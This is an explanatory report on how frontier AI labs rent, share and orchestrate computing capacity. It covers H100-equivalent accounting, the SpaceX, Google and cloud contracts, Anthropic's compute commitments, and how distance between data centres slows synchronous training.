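# Shared AI Computing Capacity: How Renting and Orchestrating Clusters Affects Competition and Access

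## What does it mean to own, rent or orchestrate AI training capacity?

Sharing AI computing capacity, or "compute", means that one organisation trains, tests or runs AI models on another's computers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. They rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Some suppliers are also rivals. Google has its own frontier lab, and so does SpaceX, which began renting computers to Anthropic in May 2026. Companies usually call this "buying" cloud compute, but "renting" is clearer because the customer owns neither the chips nor the building.

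### Chips, clusters and campuses

Training or running a modern AI model mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors do this slowly, so companies use accelerators, chips designed for this calculation. Peake, in *AI Chip Architectures*, cites Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a conventional processor. Most frontier work now runs on Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Software written for one of these families needs adapting to run well on another, so a developer that rents from several owners may have to adapt its code.

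No single accelerator can train a frontier model, so engineers put several in each server and link the servers by a network. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, is still the industry's standard point of comparison. A standard H100 server holds eight chips, and each can exchange data with the others at 450 gigabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* specification page. A cluster is a group of accelerators whose network is fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A campus is a site with one or more data centre buildings and may contain one or more clusters.

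Some AI campuses now hold hundreds of thousands of chips. SpaceX's Colossus 1, near Memphis, Tennessee, had about 230,000 Nvidia chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips.

### Training, research and inference

Developers use these machines for training, inference and research experiments. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, by passing batches of data through it. A large training run can occupy an entire cluster. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Research experiments take up much of the remaining capacity, though outsiders tend to forget them. Before the run that produces a named model, a company tests ideas at smaller scales, generates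 synthetic data and trains models it never releases, as Denain and Wu describe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development (R&D). Most of its R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Final training runs, which have the greatest need for one huge, tightly connected machine, therefore account for a minority of a frontier developer's compute use. Experiments and inference consist of many separate jobs, which a developer can run on whatever clusters it can rent, provided each cluster is big enough for its job.

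### Counting different chips in one unit

Fleets mix chips of very different speeds, so a bare chip count says little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) page gives the formula. Take the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divide by the same figure for an H100, and multiply by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak 8-bit speed)

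"8-bit" refers to a coarse number format that works well enough for AI calculations. The H100's 8-bit speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so one million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 performs about 1,299 trillion operations per second, so each counts as roughly two thirds of an H100. Colossus 1 has mostly chips of the H100's generation, plus 30,000 newer and faster ones, for a total of about 276,000 H100e. If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed.

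AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, defines the unit differently. It converts by "total processing performance", which is speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The two methods will usually agree for a chip with an 8-bit mode, but they can differ for older or unusual chips, so figures from different authors need checking before anyone adds them up.

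The larger problem is that H100e measures only theoretical peak speed, which leaves out memory, among other things. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, and Epoch AI counts each as one H100e. The think tank IFP describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100, and reads from it at 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35. This is an advantage for inference, because the chip must read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer.

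A count in H100e also leaves out network quality. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that chips constantly exchange results during training and sit idle waiting for data if the links between them are slow. Ten thousand H100s in one well-wired hall and ten thousand scattered over fifty sites both count as 10,000 H100e, but only the first group can train a large model in the ordinary way.

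A fleet's useful output also depends on how much of its peak speed it achieves. Shafiq and Biewer (2026), in *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, put the typical share at 35–50% for well-optimised work and as low as 10–20% for less optimised work. At 40%, a fleet of 100,000 H100e does as much useful calculation as one of 200,000 at 20%. Some of that gap comes from the skill of the user's engineers rather than the hardware, so two tenants who rent the same chips at the same price may get different amounts of useful calculation from them.

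These omissions matter a good deal for inference. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Using that index, Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e remains the best common unit available for comparing whole fleets, and the comparisons below rely on it, but it is better for estimating rough size than for judging what a particular cluster can do.

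The totals are also estimates, because developers rarely publish chip counts. For OpenAI, Epoch AI started from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and inferred the chips from Nvidia's sales mix. It estimated 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% range of about 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave a similar figure of 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic started from weaker evidence, a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, estimated Anthropic's capacity. In all of these figures, the compute a developer "uses" means the compute available to it, whether or not the chips are busy.

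### Owner, operator, user and scheduler

Any large AI computer involves four roles: owning the chips, operating the site (supplying power and cooling and replacing what breaks), using the capacity to run models, and scheduling which job runs on which chips and when. One company can hold all four roles, or they can be divided among several. A firm that puts its own servers in another company's building, an arrangement known as colocation, owns the chips without operating the site. An ordinary cloud customer uses chips that the cloud company owns and operates.

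Orchestration means scheduling work across many clusters, often with different chips, and moving software and data to the clusters with spare capacity. A company can do this whether it owns all of the clusters or none of them. One that talks of orchestrating instead of owning is therefore describing two separate choices, about who pays for the hardware and who directs its use.

Google comes closest to holding every role. It designs its own accelerators, probably owns more AI compute than any other firm, and has a frontier lab, Google DeepMind, to use it. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, of which about 3.4 million were running, and that DeepMind had about 1.6 million (range 1.0 to 2.5 million). The rest went to Google's other products and to outside cloud customers, including Anthropic. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting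 in October 2026.

SpaceX owns and operates Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2. Until May 2026, its own lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), was very likely their only user, but SpaceX now also rents out capacity. The word "owner" is slightly imprecise, since outside investors or data centre developers share ownership of some of the lab's data centres, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership.

OpenAI is a very large user of rented compute. At the end of 2025, it probably had somewhat more compute available than DeepMind, but it owned almost none. Its main suppliers are Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave is a "neocloud", a newer company whose main business is renting out accelerators. Some capacity passes through more than one supplier, as when Microsoft rents it from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers.

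Anthropic is also a user, with about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, and it rents from the most varied set of suppliers. According to *Anthropic, Amended*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), the company's November 2026 stock-market filing lists capacity from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, as well as leases involving Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs. Anthropic therefore has to run its work on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips at once, and it perhaps has the most obvious need of the four companies to orchestrate.

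OpenAI and Anthropic have relied on cloud companies for years, and neither gave up a fleet of its own to do so. Epoch AI notes that both are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, with Anthropic planning to buy a large number of TPUs. This does not fit well with the idea that the industry is moving from owning compute to orchestrating it. SpaceX does not fit that idea neatly either, because it still owns its machines and only lets others use some of them.

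### Forms of sharing

The simplest way to share a site is to rent all of it to one tenant. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 this way, and it is the sole or main user of the Rainier campus in Indiana. A sole tenant has the network to itself and can use the entire cluster for one job.

Reserved cloud capacity is more common. The customer contracts for a number of accelerators over a fixed period, typically five years for contracts like OpenAI's. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* explains that the customer gets reserved GPU capacity, network bandwidth and storage, not real estate. The cloud company keeps the building and can use the rest of it for other customers.

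An owner can also divide one site among several tenants. At Colossus 2, Anthropic rents part of the site while SpaceXAI keeps working there. Dividing a site lets the owner earn money from chips it does not currently need, but it limits the size of the job any one tenant can run. It also puts competitors' models and data in the same buildings, so the operator has to keep them apart.

Access to publicly funded machines works differently from renting in the cloud. National laboratories in the United States, for instance, own large GPU clusters for scientific computing and AI research. On a machine that allocates time by application, a researcher submits a proposal, reviewers award chip-hours, and the job then waits in a queue. Money matters less than it does in the cloud, but the user has little say over when the work runs or how much of the machine it gets.

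Volunteers can also pool machines for a single training run. Each participant owns and operates its own hardware, so nobody has to build a data center campus. Shared software distributes the work and combines the results over ordinary internet connections. These connections are slow and unreliable, a drawback that H100e does not measure.

### Control without ownership, and the reverse

A practical test of control is whether the user could move the chips from one job to another tomorrow. A tenant with a whole cluster usually can for as long as the lease lasts, which may not be long. From January 2027, either side can end the first of Anthropic's two SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. DeepMind doesn't depend on a lease, but it has to compete with Google's cloud customers and advertising business for chips that its parent owns.

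The hardest case to classify is a cloud company selling access to a developer's model. A business can reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of going to Anthropic directly. Anthropic books all of the revenue from these customers and passes a share to the cloud company. It also pays for the chips that serve them, as it would with other rented compute, but Epoch AI cautions that the developer may lack operational control over those chips and so be unable to move them to research. If sales through a partner's cloud fell, Anthropic might not be able to use the idle chips for a training experiment, whereas it could use chips it had reserved for itself.

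Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025, out of total revenue of $4.5 billion. From this, Epoch AI estimates that sales through the clouds came to about $1 billion and accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute. It includes this compute in Anthropic's total, reasoning that Anthropic pays for it.

OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft was different. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold products built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the chips that ran them, so Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total. They may have equalled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own rented fleet. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of that revenue, and there is now little reason to count the chips as OpenAI's, although its models still run on them.

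## Who rents computing capacity from whom, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic both started with very few suppliers. OpenAI relied on Microsoft, and Anthropic relied on Amazon and Google. Each of these suppliers had also invested in the company it supplied. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (roughly, the direct cost of serving customers) in one set of accounts, and close to half of OpenAI's total costs of $34 billion.

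### From a few suppliers to many

Both companies then added suppliers and kept their existing ones. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, in November 2025. In the same deal, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to the timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

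In April 2026 Anthropic enlarged its agreements with Google and Amazon and started renting from CoreWeave. The investment blog inter.capital puts the new Google capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts and Amazon's at up to 5 gigawatts, to be built over several years. Even the smaller figure exceeds OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025.

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, and within weeks it added part of Colossus 2. SpaceX had moved its own training to Colossus 2 and told investors that the deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". In June, Google also became a SpaceX tenant, although it has a huge computing fleet of its own.

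Google had been supplying computing capacity to its rival Anthropic for years while developing its own Gemini models. In 2026, for the first time, a company with a frontier lab rented a rival an entire site that it had built for its own models.

OpenAI and Anthropic had always rented most of their compute, and only the number of companies they rented from changed. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure.

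Meta has moved from owning compute towards renting it. It owned roughly 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented in total. From late 2025 it signed large cloud deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI expects it to use much more compute than it owns as those deals take effect. Meta could become a supplier, as SpaceX did, if its own models needed less compute than it had planned for. But it also needs its chips for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and its recent contracts suggest that it is short of compute.

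### SpaceX's contracts

SpaceX has at least three large tenants and possibly four. Anthropic appears twice in the table because it and SpaceX changed their agreement between June and October 2026.

| User | Monthly fee | Capacity | Start | End | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (June terms) | $1.25 billion | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | May 2026 | May 2029 | 90 days, after the first three months |
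| Anthropic (October terms) | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, expected in December 2026 | Not stated | May 2026, with later additions | During 2029 | 90 days, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
| Google | $920 million | About 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus CPUs and memory | October 2026 | June 2029 | 90 days, after 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | Nvidia GB300 systems at Colossus 2, number not stated | 1 July 2026 | End of 2029 | 90 days, after the first three months |
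| Unnamed customer | $1.11 billion | Not stated | 1 December 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

The Anthropic contract is the best documented because both parties have described it to investors. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares their accounts. SpaceX's June prospectus listed the $1.25 billion fee, which came to about $45 billion over three years at the full rate, with a reduced rate for May and June while SpaceX handed over the chips. Anthropic's October prospectus listed the higher fee and a total of up to $120.5 billion. The earliest date either side could give notice also moved from about August 2026 to January 2027.

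SpaceX did not file the contracts themselves. When staff at the US stock-market regulator, the SEC, asked about this, SpaceX answered that these were ordinary business agreements, that either side could end them on 90 days' notice, and that it could easily find other customers for the chips. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company had asked for the short term.

SpaceX's revenue offers a check on the two sets of terms. One client, "Customer B", accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $1.68 billion a month. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the client as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter. The monthly payment falls between the June and October rates, as one would expect while SpaceX was still delivering capacity.

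The $120.5 billion is a ceiling, and Anthropic may end up paying far less. If either party gave notice on both agreements at the first opportunity, the later one would end in late May 2027. Paying the full $3.1 billion a month for the eight months from October 2026 would come to about $25 billion, which is more than Anthropic would owe. Adding some $5 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and at most $2.5 billion for that May and June brings the total to about $32 billion, little more than a quarter of the ceiling.

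The terms of Google's deal with SpaceX come from a SpaceX filing of 5 June 2026. Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026) gives the dates and the chip count. The notice period is in the filing's text, which a forum user, SmokingJoe (2026), reposted in *SpaceX has just announced that they have entered into a $920 million*. The full fee of $920 million a month comes to about $30 billion over 33 months. Google could also terminate the deal if SpaceX failed to deliver the chips by 30 September, with a month's grace, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

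The Google contract seems to have survived that deadline. In late November, *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) cited a New York Times report that Google was paying about $800 million a month. Rounding or a late delivery might explain why this is lower than the fee in the filing, but the filing is better evidence of what Google agreed to pay.

The evidence for the other two contracts is weaker. The terms of the contract with Reflection AI, a young company that develops open-source models, come from press reports summarised in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). The reported total of $6.3 billion matches 42 months at $150 million a month. The evidence for the $1.11 billion contract is a remark by SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, at a Goldman Sachs conference in September. Johnsen did not name the customer, but *SpaceX landed its fourth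 billion-dollar AI customer* (The News International, 2026) mentions speculation that it was OpenAI.

The unnamed customer could also be Anthropic, which signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX between May and October. Anthropic's monthly fee was due to rise by about $1.85 billion, and it expected the last of the new capacity in December, when the unnamed customer's contract begins. This does not prove that the customer is Anthropic, but the $1.11 billion may already be included in Anthropic's $3.1 billion. SpaceX's customers owe it about $5.3 billion a month from December if the contracts are separate, but the total could be as low as $4.2 billion if they overlap.

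### What the fees imply per chip

Google's contract gives both a fee and a chip count, so it is possible to work out a price. An average month has about 730 hours:

$920 million ÷ 110,000 GPUs ÷ 730 hours ≈ $11.46 per GPU-hour

The same calculation for Anthropic's June terms, $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 GPUs, gives only $5.27 per GPU-hour. The other company's price was more than twice as high, which needs explaining because both companies were renting from the same provider within weeks of each other.

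Much of the price difference probably comes from the chips. Colossus 1's roughly 230,000 chips amount to about 276,000 H100e, so the 30,000 that are newer than the H100 generation count as around 2.5 H100e each. If the other 95,000 or so GPUs in Anthropic's June contract were also newer chips, Anthropic was renting about 514,000 H100e in all, at $3.33 per H100e-hour. Google's filing does not specify the GPU model. If all of Google's chips are newer ones, its price falls to $4.58 per H100e-hour, which is about 40% more than Anthropic's instead of more than double.

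OpenAI's spending allows a rough comparison with the wider market. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from about 400,000 H100e to 1.7 million. Depending on how evenly the fleet grew, it averaged between 0.9 and 1.05 million H100e over the year, so OpenAI paid an average of roughly $1.75 to $2 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI also reported in May 2026 that GPU-hour prices had risen by about 30% that year. Applying that increase gives $2.30 to $2.60, so Google's price would be nearly double. The comparison is rough because it relies on an estimate of the fleet's size and on contracts that OpenAI signed when compute was easier to find.

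Google's fee also covers more than GPUs. The filing lists CPUs, memory and "other related components", and since SpaceX runs the site, the price presumably includes electricity, cooling and the network between the chips. A customer comparing the fee with the advertised price of a bare GPU would first need to add those costs to the GPU price. The OpenAI figure already includes most of them because it comes from whole cloud bills.

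Scarcity and the short commitment more likely explain the remaining gap. Anthropic told investors that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that this cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity on multi-year terms. Anthropic did not name the seller. The sum is close to what SpaceX received from Customer B in the same quarter, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that neither company's filing connects the two.

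Nobody outside the two companies can calculate the price per chip in Anthropic's October terms, because the number of GPUs is not public. $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs at the June price per chip, or about 371,000 at Google's price.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts with the three large cloud companies are much harder to leave than its SpaceX agreements. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, took these terms from the November version of the prospectus:

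| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for a breach by Microsoft, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |

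Anthropic owes these minimum payments to the three clouds whether or not it uses the machines, provided the supplier delivers them. Spread evenly over the contract periods, the payments come to about $34 billion a year. The SpaceX agreements are the easiest for Anthropic to leave, but while they last they may cost more than all three clouds' minimum payments together, at $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year.

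Anthropic has many other suppliers, and published totals differ once these are included. After the company released its prospectus on 26 October 2026, journalists and analysts gave figures from $542 billion to about $800 billion. The October version left the company's own total blank, so readers calculated their own totals from different parts.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, started with $417 billion of contracts with various providers. To this Forlini added $125–150 billion for extra Google TPUs between 2028 and 2031, which makes $542–567 billion. Forlini listed two other sums separately. One was the $120.5 billion for SpaceX. The other was $125.2 billion of rent under five-year leases in Anthropic Direct, a programme in which the company leases chips and has partners house them. Adding these gives:

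$542–567 billion + $120.5 billion + $125.2 billion ≈ $788–813 billion

That range includes the "roughly $800b" figure in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the SpaceX contracts and the direct leases are large enough to explain the whole gap. However, the sum may count some capacity twice, since Global Data Center Hub warns that the prospectus uses overlapping measures that cannot simply be added.

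Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted the commitments differently, at no less than $475 billion for cloud capacity and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. The cloud figure includes $389.9 billion for four suppliers, which equals the October minimums for Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon and Microsoft plus the maximum for SpaceX. It therefore combines payments that Anthropic can hardly avoid with payments that it could stop in 2027.

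Anthropic has since published its own total for purchase commitments and leases. An amendment to its prospectus on 2 November put this at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, and another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. The figure was unchanged when the company's shares began trading on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). The estimate for extra TPUs is not included in the prospectus's table of obligations, so it may be additional to this total.

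Most of these commitments to suppliers are recent. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $50.2 billion of leases that had not yet started. Six months later, it had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

About $70.7 billion of the payments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of the rest falls between 2031 and 2045. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $17.0 billion in revenue and spent $9.9 billion of it on compute and infrastructure. Before its share sale, it held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover the first year of payments but only a fraction of the total.

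Some of the capacity may never be delivered. In the 2 November version, about $213.8 billion of the total was subject to termination rights or to conditions such as the supplier raising money, finding a site or getting regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the neocloud Lambda lapses if Lambda does not secure the lease on its facility. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that only 2% of the $213.8 billion was due within the first year. The $900.9 billion is therefore best read as the cost if everything goes to plan, with the near-term payments more certain than the later ones.

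### How OpenAI compares

OpenAI's spending is on a similar scale. Greg Brockman, the company's president, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in court testimony, about three times as much as in 2025. Its data centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports an internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

These figures describe annual spending and planned capacity, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion is the minimum it must pay under signed contracts, so they aren't directly comparable. Annual spending is a fairer comparison. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $18.8 billion in nine months. Even with a much larger fourth quarter, it would probably finish the year well below OpenAI's $50 billion. But its spending rose 77%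 between the second and third quarters.

### Training or inference?

Anthropic's original SpaceX contract is the clearest case of capacity rented mainly for inference. Anthropic's compute chief, Tom Brown, announced the expansion to Colossus 2. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that the compute would mainly run Claude for subscribers. That report predates the October terms, under which Anthropic pays two and a half times as much, so it is not good evidence of how Anthropic uses the capacity added later.

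Google's purpose is less clear. A Google Cloud spokesperson said that the SpaceX deal would help the company meet demand, which suggests that Google will use the capacity to serve customers. Those customers might be using Gemini or renting the GPUs to train their own models. Reflection AI needs capacity to train its own models, but the reported terms do not specify what it will run at Colossus 2. The customer and intended use of the $1.11 billion contract are also uncertain.

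The best-documented training at these sites is SpaceX's own. SpaceX stated in its May prospectus that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 while offering some of its capacity to outside customers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Anthropic's large cloud contracts set minimum payments in dollars, and the published terms do not divide the capacity between training and inference. The company's accounts give only a rough idea of the split. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and development. The $9.7 billion figure cannot be right as described, because Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the period was $8.9 billion. It probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. If the $2.4 billion was mostly compute, serving paying customers took up about a quarter of the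 $8.9 billion, and most of the rest went on work such as training and experiments. Anthropic can also move jobs between suppliers, so a cluster it rents for inference one month may run experiments the next.

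## How does distance between sites slow the training of one model?

Separate experiments can run on separate clusters, but clusters that train one model together must exchange results throughout the run. Those exchanges take longer the farther apart the clusters are.

### One synchronous training step

Training consists of a long series of steps, one for each batch of data. In the simplest arrangement, every machine has a full copy of the model, and a step goes like this:

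1. Each machine runs the model on its own share of the batch, from the first layer to the last. This is the forward pass.
2. Each machine compares the model's predictions with the correct answers and works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how every parameter should change. This backward pass produces a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter.
3. The machines combine their gradients in a network operation called all-reduce, which gives every machine the same average.
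4. Every machine uses that average to update its copy of the model.

If one machine calculates that a parameter should rise by 0.2 and another calculates 0.4, both raise it by the average, 0.3. The copies of the model are identical before the step and receive the same update, so they stay identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the whole batch.

In synchronous training, no machine can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one. A single slow or failed device therefore stalls the entire run (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, *AGORA*, 2026). Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

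A distant site can hold up the others in the same way. *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026) notes that each round is only as fast as the slowest site, and that GPUs at the other sites still draw roughly 25–35% of their peak power while they wait. Engineers call such a slow machine or link a straggler.

### Splitting the data, the layers or the calculation

The step above splits only the data, which is called data parallelism. A full copy of a frontier model does not fit in one accelerator's memory, so developers also split the model. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of machines some of the layers and passes the batch from group to group in small portions called microbatches. Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer.

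| Method | What each machine works on | What the machines exchange | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Gradients | Once per step, often in several pieces |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Intermediate results going forward, gradients coming back | Twice per microbatch at each boundary between groups of layers |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | Partial results of the layer's calculation | At every layer, for every microbatch |

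The values in the last column largely determine how much distance slows each method. Suppose a signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel between two sites, the model has 100 layers, and each step has 20 microbatches. Tensor parallelism between the sites would need at least one exchange per layer in each direction for every microbatch, or 4,000 exchanges per step. Each exchange must finish before the next layer can start, so the machines would spend at least 20 seconds of every step waiting. Data parallelism could use a single exchange per step, which would take about 10 milliseconds for the round trip plus the time to send the data.

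Developers keep tensor parallelism on the fastest and shortest links. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta arranges training jobs on about 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. Tensor parallelism stays within one zone of a building, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and data parallelism runs between buildings. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. According to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), delays are 15 times as long between zones as within a single rack of servers, and 30 times as long between buildings.

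Distance is harder to handle in pipeline parallelism, where a machine sits idle if its input has not arrived. This idle time is called a "bubble". *GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how bubbles spread. If one microbatch returns late from a distant site, the machine waiting for it starts a later microbatch late too, and the delay recurs throughout the step. The paper's remedy is to start more microbatches early, so that machines have other work while they wait. This takes extra memory, because machines must store intermediate results for each unfinished microbatch. On 64 Huawei accelerators in three data centre regions, with links of 120 km, this method cut the idle share by up to 79% and improved average step time by about 9%.

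Pipeline parallelism between sites can, however, be faster than data parallelism for models with a "mixture of experts" design, in which each piece of text passes through only some of the parameters. Many recent models use this design. Adding experts makes the gradients larger, but the intermediate results that a pipeline sends stay the same size. Li and colleagues tested both methods with the bandwidth between two clusters cut to a sixteenth of full capacity. Data parallelism between the clusters was 28% faster for a 17-billion-parameter model without experts, while pipeline parallelism was 49% faster for a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts.

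### How long one message takes

A short formula explains most of these results. It appears in Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues (2026), *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*, a simulation study from the glass and fibre maker Corning:

T = M/B + D/v

A message takes time T = M/B + D/v to arrive, where M is its size, B the link's bandwidth, D the distance and v the signal's speed. M/B is the time needed to put all the data onto the link, and D/v is the propagation delay, or the signal's travel time. Light in ordinary glass fibre covers about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so each kilometre adds about 5 microseconds (millionths of a second).

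Take two campuses joined by 16 km of ordinary fibre, a plausible length for sites in one metropolitan area, such as SpaceX's Colossus 1 and 2. The propagation delay is 16 ÷ 200,000 seconds, or 80 microseconds one way. If the link carries 100 gigabytes a second, a large and a small message compare as follows:

| Message size | Time to send (M/B) | Propagation delay (D/v) | Total | Share due to distance |
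|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | 1,000 microseconds | 80 microseconds | 1,080 microseconds | 7% |
| 1 MB | 10 microseconds | 80 microseconds | 90 microseconds | 89% |

Distance adds little to the time the 100 MB message takes, but it accounts for almost all of the time for the 1 MB message. Doubling the bandwidth would therefore cut the total by 46% for the large message and by only 6% for the small one. Travel time equals transmission time when the message is 8 MB. Over 1,000 km, the two are equal at 500 MB, so a 100 MB message would spend 5 of its 6 milliseconds travelling.

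Real messages can be smaller or larger than the 8 MB mark. Training software collects gradients into "buckets" that typically hold 1 to 100 MB, according to Papavasileiou and colleagues. Data parallelism alone produces buckets near the top of that range. Combining it with pipeline or tensor parallelism leaves each GPU with fewer gradients to send, so the messages are smaller and the delay matters more.

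In an all-reduce, the gradients must reach the other site and the combined result must come back, so Mehboob and Zink count the propagation delay twice. The GPUs often pass pieces of the gradient around a ring, and the more GPUs the ring has, the smaller the pieces.

Delay therefore tends to matter more as a job grows. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) modelled this using recordings of real AI workloads. When they raised the network delay from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond for Grok-1, a model from xAI, the running time changed by less than 0.3% on 16 GPUs but rose from about 11 seconds to 31 on 4,096 GPUs. This was a harsher test than joining two compact sites, because they lengthened the delay on every link between servers. They also kept the original pattern of messages, although real software might choose a better one for a slower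 network.

### Hiding communication behind calculation

A machine can keep calculating while a message travels. The backward pass starts at the last layer, so the machine can send that layer's gradients as soon as they are ready, while it calculates those for the earlier layers. If the exchange finishes before the calculation does, it doesn't lengthen the step.

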